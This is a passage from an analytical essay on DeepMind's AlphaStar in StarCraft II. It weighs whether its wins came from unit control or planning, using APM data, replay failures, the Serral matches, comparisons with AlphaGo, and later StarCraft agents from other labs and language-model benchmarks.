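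The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues shows that not every real-time strategy game needs a league. Its most persistent human challenger had 256 games to find a weakness, far more than any of AlphaStar's anonymous opponents had, and still lost most of them. But Generals.io has only one kind of unit, which leaves much less room for one army to counter another than in StarCraft II.

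## Did AlphaStar win by planning or by unit control?

League training rewards any method that wins, so an agent that can win its battles by controlling units faster and more precisely than any person has little incentive to find a better strategy. Many StarCraft players who watched the January 2019 broadcast suspected that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa this way, rather than by planning better.

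DeepMind took the opposite view in its January announcement, crediting the wins to better decisions rather than clicking speed, reaction time or the raw interface. In support, it reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as the two professionals did. A new agent that had to move a camera was almost as strong, on DeepMind's internal rating scale, as one that could see everything at once.

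The camera comparison doesn't test the suspicion that AlphaStar won by unit control. DeepMind rated both agents in games against other AlphaStar agents, which could all act with the same speed and precision, so the ratings could not show how much these abilities helped against people.

### Why actions per minute mislead

Average actions per minute (APM) doesn't show how a player's actions are spread over time. Irpan reports that DeepMind said it limited the January version to at most 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The first limit allows 50 actions in 5 seconds, so an agent could take all 50 within 2 seconds, a rate of 1,500 APM, without exceeding it. Viewers saw bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM, far above anything they had seen from a person.

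Average APM also counts actions that do nothing. Professionals click the same spot repeatedly or flick between groups of units to keep their hands warm, and TLO's 678 APM came partly from keyboard settings that repeat a command rapidly. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts did about equally well against the built-in opponent in a normal game, where he averaged 50 APM, and in one full of pointless clicks, where he averaged 130.

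Korzekwa then checked the replays to see what the players were doing at their fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average APM than MaNa and a lower five-second peak (495 APM to his 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, with commands that each had an effect.

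Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals to find out how fast people act in battle. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were typically 200 to 350, and he found none clearly above about 450. AlphaStar needed a combat peak of nearly 500 in each of its wins over MaNa, and six times it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds. One professional won his match with a combat peak of 215. These figures are approximate because Korzekwa chose the peaks, judged by eye which ones counted as combat, and says he is no expert at the game. The difference is still large enough to make speed a substantial reason for the January wins.

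AlphaStar's control was precise as well as fast. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, and MaNa countered with Immortals, slow, heavily armoured walkers that normally beat them. Stalkers can jump a short distance, so a player can keep the whole group firing by pulling each one back just before it dies. Irpan describes AlphaStar doing this with three groups at once until the Immortals were gone. He suspects that building so many Stalkers might only work with superhuman control.

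Boing Boing summarised the Finnish writer Aleksi Pietikäinen's explanation for the bursts. He suggested that AlphaStar had learned pointless clicks from human games, and that these would have used up its allowed actions under a strict limit. DeepMind therefore had to loosen the limit, in his account, and the agent then learned to use the extra actions in battle. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons. If it was right about the January version, the problem did not last, as AlphaStar Final's replays contain few wasted clicks.

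### The rules for AlphaStar Final

David Choi of DeepMind, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, explains in a 2020 thesis why such rules matter for research as well as for fairness. Chess with no time limit is mostly a problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond per move leaves almost no time to plan. Winning demonstrates a different ability in each, even though the pieces move the same way. StarCraft's designers likewise balanced its units for players with human hands.

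| | January version | AlphaStar Final |
|---|---|---|
| View | everything its units can see | full details only inside a movable camera |
| Action limit | 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 300 over 60 | 22 different actions in any 5 seconds |
| Delays | 350 ms from observation to action | about 110 ms for processing, plus 370 ms on average between looks |
| Races and maps | Protoss against Protoss, one map | all three races, four maps |

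The two action limits use different units. An AlphaStar action combines a selection, a command and a target, which DeepMind says the game's counter records as up to three actions. Twenty-two AlphaStar actions in five seconds can therefore show up as almost 800 APM. However, camera moves count toward the limit of 22, while the game's counter ignores them.

The delays matter because AlphaStar decides in advance when to look at the game again. If a surprise attack begins between two looks, AlphaStar doesn't see it until the next one. If the looks were evenly spaced, that wait would average 185 milliseconds, and processing would add another 110 milliseconds. The real average is longer because the gaps vary and a surprise is more likely to fall in a long one. AlphaStar sometimes schedules its next look several seconds ahead and cannot look sooner.

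Vinyals and colleagues measured the resulting speeds in the public games. Playing Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 205 actions per minute (APM), and its human opponents averaged 234. The fastest 0.1% of moments were above 537 APM for AlphaStar and above 907 APM for the humans. AlphaStar's play no longer had most of the bursts of rapid actions that had angered viewers in January.

Liu found that AlphaStar averaged 182 effective actions per minute (EPM) across the 30 Protoss games, while its opponents averaged 154. About 91 percent of AlphaStar's actions were effective, compared with 62 percent of the humans'. At one point in one game, the human player had twice AlphaStar's total actions per minute (461 against 221) but less than a quarter of its EPM (48 against 221).

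Liu also excludes camera moves, which made up about half of the human players' operations but only a third of AlphaStar's, partly because people often scroll the view in many small steps while AlphaStar jumps to a new spot. Multiplying each side's EPM by the share of its operations that were not camera moves gives 124 effective non-camera actions per minute for AlphaStar and 78 for its opponents, an advantage of 58 percent.

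That figure is probably too high. If the game's counter ignores camera moves, as DeepMind says, then EPM never included them and Liu subtracts them twice. Liu's counts support this. Per game, AlphaStar made 55 percent as many operations as its opponents counting camera moves and 73 percent as many without them. Its APM was 81 percent of theirs, closer to the second ratio. The advantage in effective actions would then be the original 182 to 154, or 18 percent.

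Limiting the number of actions does not remove AlphaStar's advantage in accuracy. To make one injured unit in a crowd retreat, a person has to move the mouse to that unit, click it, and then move the mouse to the destination. AlphaStar specifies the unit and the destination at once. In one of Liu's examples, Zerglings, which are small, fast Zerg attackers, ran into AlphaStar's base. A sensible human would have evacuated the workers. AlphaStar fought back with them, kept swapping injured workers out of the overlapping crowd, and lost none.

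The example also shows why control and strategy are hard to separate. Defending with workers is a good plan only for a player who won't misclick. AlphaStar trained with its own control, so it learned strategies that suit that control. Liu suggests forcing a program to make mistakes in 5 percent or more of its commands, so that it has to win by means other than precise control.

TLO, who helped DeepMind set these conditions and thought them fair, wrote that AlphaStar Final felt very different from the January version and that its control was excellent but theoretically achievable by a human. When he attacked in several places, he wrote, it didn't always catch everything at once. TLO co-authored the paper, so he isn't independent. But Korzekwa, who was highly critical of the January matches, looked at replays that players had posted from the public tests and found that AlphaStar peaked at only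 about 380 APM, and not during combat.

### What happens when the limit changes

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits, from no actions allowed to no limit, in the same short single-map runs as their other ablations. If AlphaStar's strength came mainly from speed, a looser limit should have helped.

Loosening AlphaStar's action limit did not make it stronger. The agent with the normal limit rated 1,540, and every other setting rated lower, including twice the limit and no limit. An agent without a limit could play exactly as the limited one does, so its lower rating must come from what it learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may spend its training on refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. Irpan had proposed the same idea in February 2019, writing that if AlphaStar relied too heavily on Stalker control, tighter limits should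 force it to learn something else. A forum member replying to youngjiddle (2019) similarly understood from an interview with DeepMind and TLO that AlphaStar became more strategic when its mechanical abilities were weaker.

Tighter limits on actions also made the agent weaker, so speed still mattered. Yet even the weakest agent that could act at all rated 1,145, over 500 points above the built-in elite opponent, a gap that means winning about nine games in ten. The tightest limit was a tenth of the normal one, or about 26 actions a minute, a beginner's pace. AlphaStar's method could therefore produce an agent that made good enough choices to beat the game's scripted opponent while acting very slowly.

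The experiment doesn't show how much speed helped against professionals, because the test opponents were other AlphaStar agents and the runs lasted a small fraction of a main agent's training. An unlimited agent might have overtaken the others after 44 days of training, and superhuman control might help more against people, who can't match it.

### Games in which the plan failed

The best-known failure is the live game that MaNa won on 24 January 2019, the first in which AlphaStar had to use a camera. According to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*, AlphaStar started stronger but then made blunders that MaNa exploited. MaNa kept harassing its base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport. One Phoenix, a fighter that attacks aircraft, would have dealt with it, but AlphaStar chased it with three Oracles, which cannot attack flying units.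 MaNa also kept an Observer, an invisible scout, in AlphaStar's base to watch what it was building, and AlphaStar never responded.

Korzekwa considers three explanations for MaNa's win: the camera was an extra burden, the agent had trained for only seven days, or AlphaStar had always had weaknesses and MaNa finally found one. He leans towards the first two, noting that agents with comparable training lost 94 percent of their games to those that had beaten MaNa. DeepMind's ratings make this less convincing, because they put the camera agent at more than 7,000 MMR, about level with the agents that had beaten MaNa 5–0, and already included the burden of the camera. On that evidence, the agent was about as good as its predecessors against the league but had a weakness that the league never exposed, though a single game can't settle the question.

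AlphaStar showed similar weaknesses in the public games. In one, the midpoint version, playing Terran, surrounded its new units with its own factories, trapping them. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the factories and immediately began rebuilding it, before the units could leave. Korzekwa also found games in which AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base.

Building placement is hard to learn from wins and losses because moving one building slightly almost never decides a game, even though the layout of the whole base often does. Terran players close off the entrance to their base by raising Supply Depots to form a wall. In another game, AlphaStar put its depots near the entrance but left a gap, and raised them after the enemy had already run through. It had apparently learned from people to build there and to raise the depots under attack, but not that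 the wall has to be closed.

Liu's replay study adds several cases from AlphaStar Final:

- A Zerg opponent defended with Lurkers, which attack while invisible. AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated for minutes, and it never built a unit that could reveal them, although it had everything it needed to do so.
- As Terran, AlphaStar repeatedly tried to put up buildings on ground covered by Zerg creep, where the rules forbid it. It was still trying more than four minutes after it began.
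- In a game where both armies attacked the other's base, AlphaStar had 135 supply, a measure of army and workers together, to its opponent's 38. It lost because the opponent destroyed its buildings faster and hid some of his own. AlphaStar neither searched for them properly nor put up a hidden building itself.

AlphaStar's scouting varied by race. Its Protoss agent scouted most. Its Zerg agent sent only Overlords, which are much slower than workers, and it sometimes lost to early attacks it had not seen coming. Its Terran agent mostly didn't scout, except to check for buildings hidden near its base when the opponent was also Terran.

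Liu also found the openings repetitive. In 93 percent of its Zerg games, AlphaStar quickly built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a mid-game ground unit. Its Protoss agent opened the same way against every race. This repetition hurt AlphaStar little in its anonymous games, but an opponent who has seen an opening before can prepare a counter.

### The matches with Serral

Visitors to Blizzard's BlizzCon convention in November 2019 could play against AlphaStar. Serral, a Zerg player who had won the 2018 world championship, also played it and lost four of five games. Choi describes the matches as an extra evaluation done after the *Nature* paper. The details below come from a player's analysis of the games.

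AlphaStar won all three of its games as Protoss, its strongest race, with excellent production and control. It often attacked with several Disruptors at once. These units fire slow, devastating shots and are very hard for people to coordinate. But AlphaStar also left gaps between its buildings, which let Serral's units reach its workers. In one of these games, it built the wrong units for Serral's army, lost its whole force and barely won with a last attack. In its game as Zerg, it narrowly won with a polished early attack that the analyst thought Serral could have stopped by playing more safely.

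Playing Terran against Serral's Zerg, AlphaStar built units that are good against an early attack, kept building them after Serral moved on to a powerful late-game army, and lost. The analyst attributed this to the league, where AlphaStar's Zerg agents usually attacked early, so its Terran agent had hardly ever practised against a late-game Zerg army. If so, the loss is stronger evidence of a gap in its training opponents than of an inability to plan. But a player that could work out a response from the units it faced would not have needed that practice.

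AlphaStar's four wins in five games against Serral, a world champion, are strong evidence of skill, but the conditions favoured AlphaStar. A forum member in the discussion with youngjiddle noted that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts, which matter a great deal at his speed. A streamer who also played without his own setup won seven of ten games against AlphaStar at the same event, and by the end he seemed to have worked out how to beat it.

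### The evidence for good strategy

Earlier programs were much faster but failed, which showed that speed helps little without a strategy. Irpan points out that good unit control itself consists of many quick judgements about whether a fight is worth taking. TLO similarly found AlphaStar Final very skilled at assessing its position and choosing when to engage.

AlphaStar's economy was strong in nearly every account. In January, it built more workers than professionals considered efficient, which *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* listed among its questionable decisions. The extra workers made enemy raids less damaging. Some players thought AlphaStar had discovered something useful, but nearly two years and about a thousand games later, a follower of the leading Korean league had not seen one professional build extra workers for that reason. Doing so may have been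 a mistake that AlphaStar was strong enough to overcome, or a good idea only for a player with its unit control.

AlphaStar did some scouting. In the interview at BlizzCon, DeepMind showed games in which AlphaStar checked early for a particular Zerg building, and others in which it tried to hide a Dark Shrine from its opponent. Despite his complaints, Liu rates its scouting above that of scripted programs.

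AlphaStar's mix of units changed greatly over training. DeepMind's January announcement describes a league that first favoured risky early attacks and later abandoned them for stronger economies. Kelazhur, a professional player whom DeepMind consulted, said that AlphaStar's style was entirely its own and made him doubt how much of the game professionals had explored. This doesn't contradict Liu's complaint, because a program can have an unusual style and repeat it in every game. MaNa also praised the strategies but said he could still spot weaknesses.

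The evidence comes in two kinds, which deserve different amounts of trust.

| Finding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Combat peaks near 500 APM in January | measured from replays, though one person judged what counted as combat |
| 182 EPM against 154 for AlphaStar Final | measured by the game |
| Looser and tighter limits both lower the rating | controlled experiment, in short training runs |
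| Unit mixes changed during training | measured in the league |
| Few scouts, repeated openings | one researcher's reading of 90 replays |
| Trapped units, no answer to Lurkers or late-game armies | individual games, described by players and researchers |
| Fair conditions, good judgement of fights | opinions of professionals who worked with DeepMind |

The measurements mostly concern speed. AlphaStar Final had a modest advantage in effective actions, far too small to explain its results by itself. The claims about planning rest mostly on people watching games. Viewers notice a comical mistake more readily than a sound decision, and human Grandmasters make mistakes too. But several observers independently describe the same kind of failure, in which AlphaStar meets something unfamiliar and keeps doing what it was doing. David Churchill, a researcher Garisto (2019) interviewed when the paper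 came out, also named strategies AlphaStar hadn't seen before as a weakness, though he called it the strongest StarCraft program up to then.

### What would count as planning?

AlphaStar could learn behaviour that looks like planning without comparing possible futures during a match. Building extra workers, for example, weakens a player's army at first and helps minutes later, but AlphaStar could learn to do it simply because games with more workers ended in more wins. Many human professionals do much the same. A former semi-professional player who coached others argues that professionals devise strategies between games, practise them dozens of times, and during a game mostly follow a decision tree they already know. In his view, people can physically click as fast as AlphaStar did in January but can't decide what to click that quickly, so speed is itself a StarCraft skill.

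Under a stricter standard, a player is planning only if its choices depend on consequences minutes away and change when new information changes those consequences. A memorised build order fails this standard, and a well-learned decision tree meets it only in the situations it covers. AlphaStar met it in situations the league had prepared it for and often failed elsewhere. It could defend against the usual cannon rush, but when one opponent put an armed tower between two Pylons in a narrow space, AlphaStar split up its workers, failed to destroy the tower and lost.

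Replays can't settle how far AlphaStar's decision tree reached, because each game happens only once. A better experiment would start AlphaStar from the same position many times and change one thing it has scouted, such as whether the enemy has a building that unlocks aircraft. If its production over the next three minutes changed sensibly, even for combinations of buildings that are rare in human games and in the league, that would be good evidence of planning. The closest test in the *Nature* paper is against held-out agents, where AlphaStar improved steadily. But those agents' strategies and AlphaStar's own openings both came from human games, so the test measures how many answers it knew, not whether it could find new ones.

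AlphaStar differs most clearly from a human professional over several games. A person who loses to a trick expects it the next time, but AlphaStar's weights don't change during or between matches, so the same trick can work again, as it apparently did for the streamer at BlizzCon.

### The same doubt about AlphaGo

AlphaGo can't have won through faster control, and its search compares possible continuations before every move. But some of the doubt about planning also applies to AlphaGo, because its search covers few lines of play and relies on networks that judge positions from learned patterns.

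Ladders are a good test of planning because reading one takes little else. AlphaGo Zero learned to read them surprisingly late, although beginners learn them early. Every move in a ladder is forced, and the same exchange repeats until the fleeing stones reach either a friendly stone or the edge. Each of AlphaGo Zero's simulations adds one position to the search tree, so following a ladder for 40 moves takes at least 40 simulations along that one line. Until the network learns to give the forced moves a high probability, the search will turn to other moves long before it gets that far.

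AlphaGo Zero played well in other respects before it understood ladders, so strong play in Go did not require a skill that people consider basic to planning ahead. The ring attack on KataGo shows that even a far stronger program that uses search can have a similar gap. Still, once its network made the right moves likely enough, AlphaGo Zero could work out during a game whether a particular ladder succeeded. AlphaStar could rely only on its training when it faced Lurkers it could not see.

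## Did AlphaStar's results follow AlphaGo's course?

AlphaStar's results followed AlphaGo's at first. AlphaGo beat its first professional opponent 5–0, and AlphaStar won all ten games against its first two. AlphaGo then kept improving until no human could win a game against it. AlphaStar reached the top league on Battle.net but remained below the strongest professionals, and DeepMind stopped improving it soon afterwards.

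### The two records

The table counts months from each program's first win over a professional, in October 2015 for AlphaGo and December 2018 for AlphaStar.

| Month | AlphaGo | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fan beats Fan Hui 5–0 (Elo 3,144) | January version beats TLO and MaNa 5–0 each |
| 1 | | a prototype with a camera loses one game to MaNa |
| 5 | Lee beats Lee Sedol 4–1 (3,739) | |
| 8 | | reaches Grandmaster level with all three races |
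| 11 | | wins four of five informal games against Serral |
| 15 | Master beats leading professionals 60–0 (4,858) | |
| 24 | DeepMind publishes Zero, which beat Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11 (5,185) | |

The AlphaGo ratings come from a tournament among programs, and the match scores agree with them fairly well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. The version of AlphaGo Zero that won 100–0 was smaller and had trained for three days, while the version rated 5,185 had twice as many blocks of layers and had trained for 40 days.

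AlphaGo gained about 600 Elo points between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches and about 1,100 in the next ten months, a steady pace of more than 100 points a month. Later versions also needed less hardware to play. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors and AlphaGo Lee on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own chips for neural networks. Master and Zero each ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

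Better methods probably account for much of the second gain. Silver and colleagues trained the old and new network designs on the same set of games and compared the resulting programs. Replacing the plain convolutional network with a residual one added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about as much. AlphaGo Master already had both changes.

AlphaStar has no comparable series of ratings because DeepMind tightened the rules between versions. AlphaStar Final could therefore be a better player than the January version and still get worse results. In January, DeepMind estimated from games between agents that its best ones were above 7,000 MMR. No agent that later played on Battle.net came within 700 points of that figure. The stricter rules may explain part of the gap, but it is also doubtful that ratings from games between agents reliably predict results against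 people.

### What the ladder test measured

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net's European server against opponents assigned by the matchmaking system. It entered one agent per race at three stages of training.

| Stage | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation learning only | 30 | average of 3,699 MMR, top 16% of players |
| After 27 days in the league | 60 | top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; top 0.15% on average |

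AlphaStar received no information about its opponents, and the opponents did not know which of their games were against a program.

Blizzard had changed the set of seven tournament maps a few weeks earlier. Instead of retraining the agents, DeepMind had them play only on the four maps kept from the old set. Human players can also exclude maps as long as they keep at least four, so DeepMind (2019) could reasonably describe the maps and conditions as the same ones human players get.

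Players began to recognise the midpoint agents after 50 games, and DeepMind ended that stage while the ratings were still rising. For the last stage it spread the games over several accounts and calculated the ratings itself. Blizzard's model gives the probability that a player rated r beats an opponent rated s as

Φ((r − s) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equally rated players each win half the time, and a player 568 points ahead wins 84 percent of games. AlphaStar's rating is the value of r that makes its actual wins and losses most probable. As a check, Vinyals and colleagues applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and got 6,334, compared with Battle.net's figure of 6,336.

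TLO is rated higher than all three AlphaStar agents. Under the formula, the Protoss agent would win 46 percent of its games against him, the Terran agent 31 percent and the Zerg agent 19 percent. These ratings are imprecise, because 30 games against equally strong opponents give a standard error of about 130 points. The Protoss agent may therefore have been slightly stronger than TLO, but the Zerg agent was almost certainly weaker.

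AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of the server's roughly 90,000 active players, which leaves up to 180 people ahead of it, whereas nobody was ahead of AlphaGo by early 2017. AlphaStar's test was also easier in one respect, since Lee Sedol, unlike AlphaStar's opponents, knew what he was playing and had five games to adapt.

### How much training each system had

AlphaStar's league used 32 TPUs for each of its 12 agents, 384 in all, for 44 days. About 50,000 CPU cores ran the game, with 192,000 matches in progress at any moment.

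Vinyals and colleagues report AlphaStar's training in steps rather than games. A main agent trained for about 1.7 × 10^11 steps, using each stretch of play twice. At about 1,250 decisions a game, that is roughly 70 million games per agent and several hundred million for the league.

| | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaStar league, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million | several hundred million |
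| Times a network chose or judged a move during those games | about 1 trillion | about 7 trillion | 1 to 2 trillion |

AlphaStar therefore played at least ten times as many games as the longer AlphaGo Zero run, but its networks made fewer evaluations because it did not search before each move. These are rough estimates, and one AlphaStar evaluation may take more or less computation than one of AlphaGo Zero's. Even so, they show that which system trained more depends on whether we count games or evaluations.

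AlphaStar's own versions are easier to compare. According to Irpan, the agents of January 2019 each trained on 16 TPUs for 14 days. AlphaStar Final's agents each used about six times as much computation, but they trained on a harder version of the game.

### How the forecasts fared

| Forecast | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan, March 2016 | a win over a professional, in five to ten years | it took just under three |
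| Survey of machine learning researchers, 2016 | even odds of beating the best players at least half the time, within about six years | no clear test |
| David Churchill, August 2017 | a win over a human, in five years | it took 16 months |
| Irpan, February 2019 | beating any professional with any races and maps within a year, if the only new restriction was a camera | DeepMind added other restrictions |
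| Irpan, February 2019 | the same with a cap on bursts of about 700 APM, at odds better than even | it did not happen |

Forecasters who wrote before AlphaStar's first wins expected such wins to take longer than they did. Churchill had good reason for caution, since the learning agents that Vinyals and colleagues tested in 2017 had made no meaningful progress on the full game. Irpan had said in 2016 that a win within a year would make him seriously revise his view of how fast machine learning was moving. DeepMind took three years, far longer than the timeline he would have found shocking.

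The milestone in the 2016 survey led by Katja Grace was much harder than beating one professional once. The median forecast for reaching it was about six years, or about 2022. AlphaStar came closest when it won four of five games against Serral, but those games were informal and too few to establish a win rate.

After the first wins, Irpan's forecasts erred in the other direction. His first one-year forecast was never fairly tested, because it assumed that DeepMind would add a camera and change nothing else. The second assumed an APM limit close to AlphaStar Final's. AlphaStar Final's Protoss agent peaked at 621 APM, within Irpan's cap, and rated about level with TLO, so it could not have been a favourite against every professional. Irpan also expected DeepMind to keep choosing a different agent for each game, as it had against TLO and MaNa, but on Battle.net one agent per race played all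 the games at each stage.

His forecasts rested on the theory that the slow part of a project is finding out what makes learning work at all, and that going from decent to professional play "just needs more data and training time". AlphaStar's progress on the ladder partly supports this theory. Between the 27th and 44th days of training, it moved from the top 0.5 percent of players to the top 0.15 percent. On a server of 90,000 people, that reduced the number of players ahead of it from about 450 to about 135. Its progress was far from a plateau, and it needed no new idea between those two dates.

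AlphaGo's record fits Irpan's argument less well than it first appears. AlphaGo Master used a new network design and a new training method, so more training alone does not explain its improvement over the version that beat Lee Sedol. If AlphaStar needed a similar step to surpass the best professionals, Irpan's argument gives no reason to expect it on schedule, because he says finding new methods is the slow part of a project.

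Experts disagreed even about the result published in *Nature*. At the time, the AI researcher Jon Dodge said that he had not expected such "superhuman" play for another couple of years, while Churchill said that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Both statements can be reasonable, as AlphaStar was better than nearly all StarCraft players but worse than the very best.

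Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. He dates beginner level to 1998, when the original StarCraft came out, though this is an impression from conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. For professional level he uses AlphaStar's win over MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit, but he adds that the win does not show that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. The gap between about 13th in the world and first is small compared with the progress programs had made in those 21 years, and AlphaStar had 11 months to close it before its last known matches.

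### Why a missing champion is weak evidence

David Silver, who led the project with Oriol Vinyals, said in October 2019 that the lab "may rest at this point". DeepMind returned to StarCraft II in 2023 with *AlphaStar Unplugged*, but only to study learning from recorded games.

DeepMind kept developing AlphaGo for 19 months after it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. If DeepMind had stopped there, AlphaGo's record would have ended with a match in which it lost one of five games to a human, and people would still be arguing about whether it was really better than the best professionals. AlphaStar's case is different because AlphaGo had by then beaten one of the greatest living players in a formal match, and AlphaStar had not.

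The researchers may have stopped because further improvement looked too expensive, because they wanted to work on something else, or because they thought Grandmaster level had already made the scientific point. They may also have tried to go further and failed. Silver's remark doesn't show which of these happened. The lack of a superhuman AlphaStar is therefore only slight evidence against the view that one was within reach, and the ratings that were still rising are slight evidence for it.

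Better evidence would come from another group that carried on with similar methods, and several groups tried.

### What other laboratories reached

Nobody has repeated DeepMind's experiment at full size. The later projects saved computation mainly by training for one race on one map.

| | AlphaStar Final | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | all three races, four maps | Zerg against Zerg, one map | Terran against Terran, one map |
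| Camera | yes | no | no |
| Human games used | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
| Size of the networks | 139 million weights | 20 million | 49 million |
| Matches running at once | 192,000 | 6,300 | 1,000 per agent |
| Length of training | 44 days | 33 days | 58 days |
| Best result against people | Grandmaster on Battle.net | 5–0 and 4–1 against two Master players | 2–0 against each of two top professionals |

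Tencent's agent beat a player from the Diamond league 5–0 after eight days of training, and later beat two players from Master, the league just below Grandmaster. But neither Master player specialised in Zerg, the race they had to play. The training also included a few hand-written rules, which *TStarBot-X* describes as necessary because an agent might make a key decision correctly only once in thousands of steps. One rule was to produce an Overseer, which can reveal invisible units, when the enemy seemed about to build Lurkers. AlphaStar Final had failed in that situation in one of its public games.

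The strongest result against professionals came from the Beijing company inspir.ai. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's agent, which trained in the same two stages as AlphaStar, imitation and then a league. The agent first played five-game series against progressively stronger human players while it was still training.

| Days of training | Opponent's rating | SCC's result |
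|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3,800 (Diamond) | 5–0 |
| 30 | 5,000 (Master) | 4–1 |
| 39 | 5,500 (Grandmaster) | 3–2 |
| 47 | 5,200 (Grandmaster) | 5–0 |

On 21 June 2020, SCC won all four games of a live event against TIME and TooDming, who had both won professional tournaments. Four games are a small sample, since a program only as good as its opponents would win all four about 6 percent of the time. The conditions were also close to those of AlphaStar's January version, because SCC didn't have to move a camera and played one kind of match on one map. SCC had no explicit cap on its actions. It averaged around 400 actions per minute (APM) late in training, with peaks just below 1,000, which Wang and colleagues consider comparable to top human players. AlphaStar Final averaged between 200 and 259 APM.

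Both professionals said afterwards that SCC's economy and constant harassment impressed them more than its unit control, which still had room for improvement. Against TIME, SCC built large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, and kept them landed, which people seldom do. Some players have since copied the tactic.

SCC's result is more interesting for the comparison with Go because SCC used much less computing power than AlphaStar. Its learner processed about 800 steps a second for each agent, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar. Over 58 days, that is about 4 billion steps, or one fortieth of what an AlphaStar main agent used. Wang and colleagues describe the reduction as an order of magnitude, based on SCC's 30 years of play per agent and the 200 years that DeepMind had published for the January version of AlphaStar.

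SCC also generalised well beyond its training. During reinforcement learning it faced only Terran opponents on one map, yet it won at least 96 percent of its games against the strongest cheating built-in opponent with every race on three maps, one of which it had never seen. This is some evidence against the worry that an agent would have to learn each race and map almost from scratch, though a scripted opponent is a much easier test than a professional.

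The Chinese company SenseTime (2022) announced that its agent DI-star had matched top professionals after five weeks of training and 100 million games, over three times as many as in AlphaGo Zero's longer run. The announcement gives no scores, and the former Chinese champion it quotes in support works for SenseTime. DI-star's code and some of its agents are public. According to SourcePulse's *DI-star by opendilab*, a summary of the project's code page, the released agents play only Zerg against Zerg, at Diamond level after imitation and at Master or Grandmaster level after reinforcement learning. This is a strong result for an open project, but a weaker claim than matching top professionals.

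### StarCraft agents in 2025 and 2026

No system is known to have beaten the best professionals in a formal match under limits like AlphaStar Final's. Research has moved to other goals. *TacticCraft* (2025) still treats DI-star, by then three years old, as a state-of-the-art agent, and adds small modules to it so that it can follow tactical instructions in ordinary language. The paper criticizes earlier StarCraft agents for pursuing win rates at the expense of variety and human-like play.

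Much of the recent work uses language models, which have had no special training in StarCraft and play it far worse than AlphaStar did. One obstacle is that the game continues while they think. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had coding agents built on these models play 171 matches of the original StarCraft against one another. None played beyond a beginner's level. The leading models took between 8 and 26 actions a minute. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based, so their bases fell while they were still thinking. Newer models were more aware of the time they lost by thinking. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's Astra model, won all 18 of its games, taking about 13 actions a minute and costing $10.54 a game.

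Using the language model only for planning helps. The agent in *JEV-Star* (2026) uses GPT-6 to plan and a control component that acts without waiting for it. It won all four completed games against built-in opponents that play by the normal rules, including two against the strongest of these, "elite". Without GPT-6, the control component failed to win within 20 minutes. The full agent lost the one game it played against the next level, where the built-in opponent can see more of the map than the rules allow.

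AlphaStar's imitation agents beat the elite opponent in 96 percent of games in 2019, before any reinforcement learning. The GPT-6 agent won both of its games, but two games are too few to say whether it is as good. Progress has still been quick, since an earlier agent that used GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games against an opponent two levels lower. Some new papers understate what current models can do because they test old ones. For example, *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tests its agent with four models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, mostly against opponents one or two levels below elite.

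Language models do better when they write a program that plays for them, since the program can act at full speed. Coding agents have produced one that beats StarCraft II's strongest cheating opponent every time. In a harder test, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a Protoss program for the original StarCraft, starting from a skeleton that could only mine. The programs played a fixed set of opponents, most of which people had written over much longer periods. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7 percent of its games against the three strongest human-written programs. Even human-written programs of that kind had never beaten a professional when AlphaStar appeared.

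The one-hour limit is part of the reason, as McPheeters acknowledges. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the strongest opponents during that hour. GPT-6 Astra started playing those opponents early, while its own program was still losing every time.

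## Where else have AlphaGo's methods carried over?

AlphaGo combined policy and value networks, imitation of human games, self-play and tree search. Researchers have since built strong programs for Dota 2, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy, using different parts of this combination. Each of these games lacks some feature that made Go convenient for AlphaGo's methods.

### Dota 2: self-play on a very large scale

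Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

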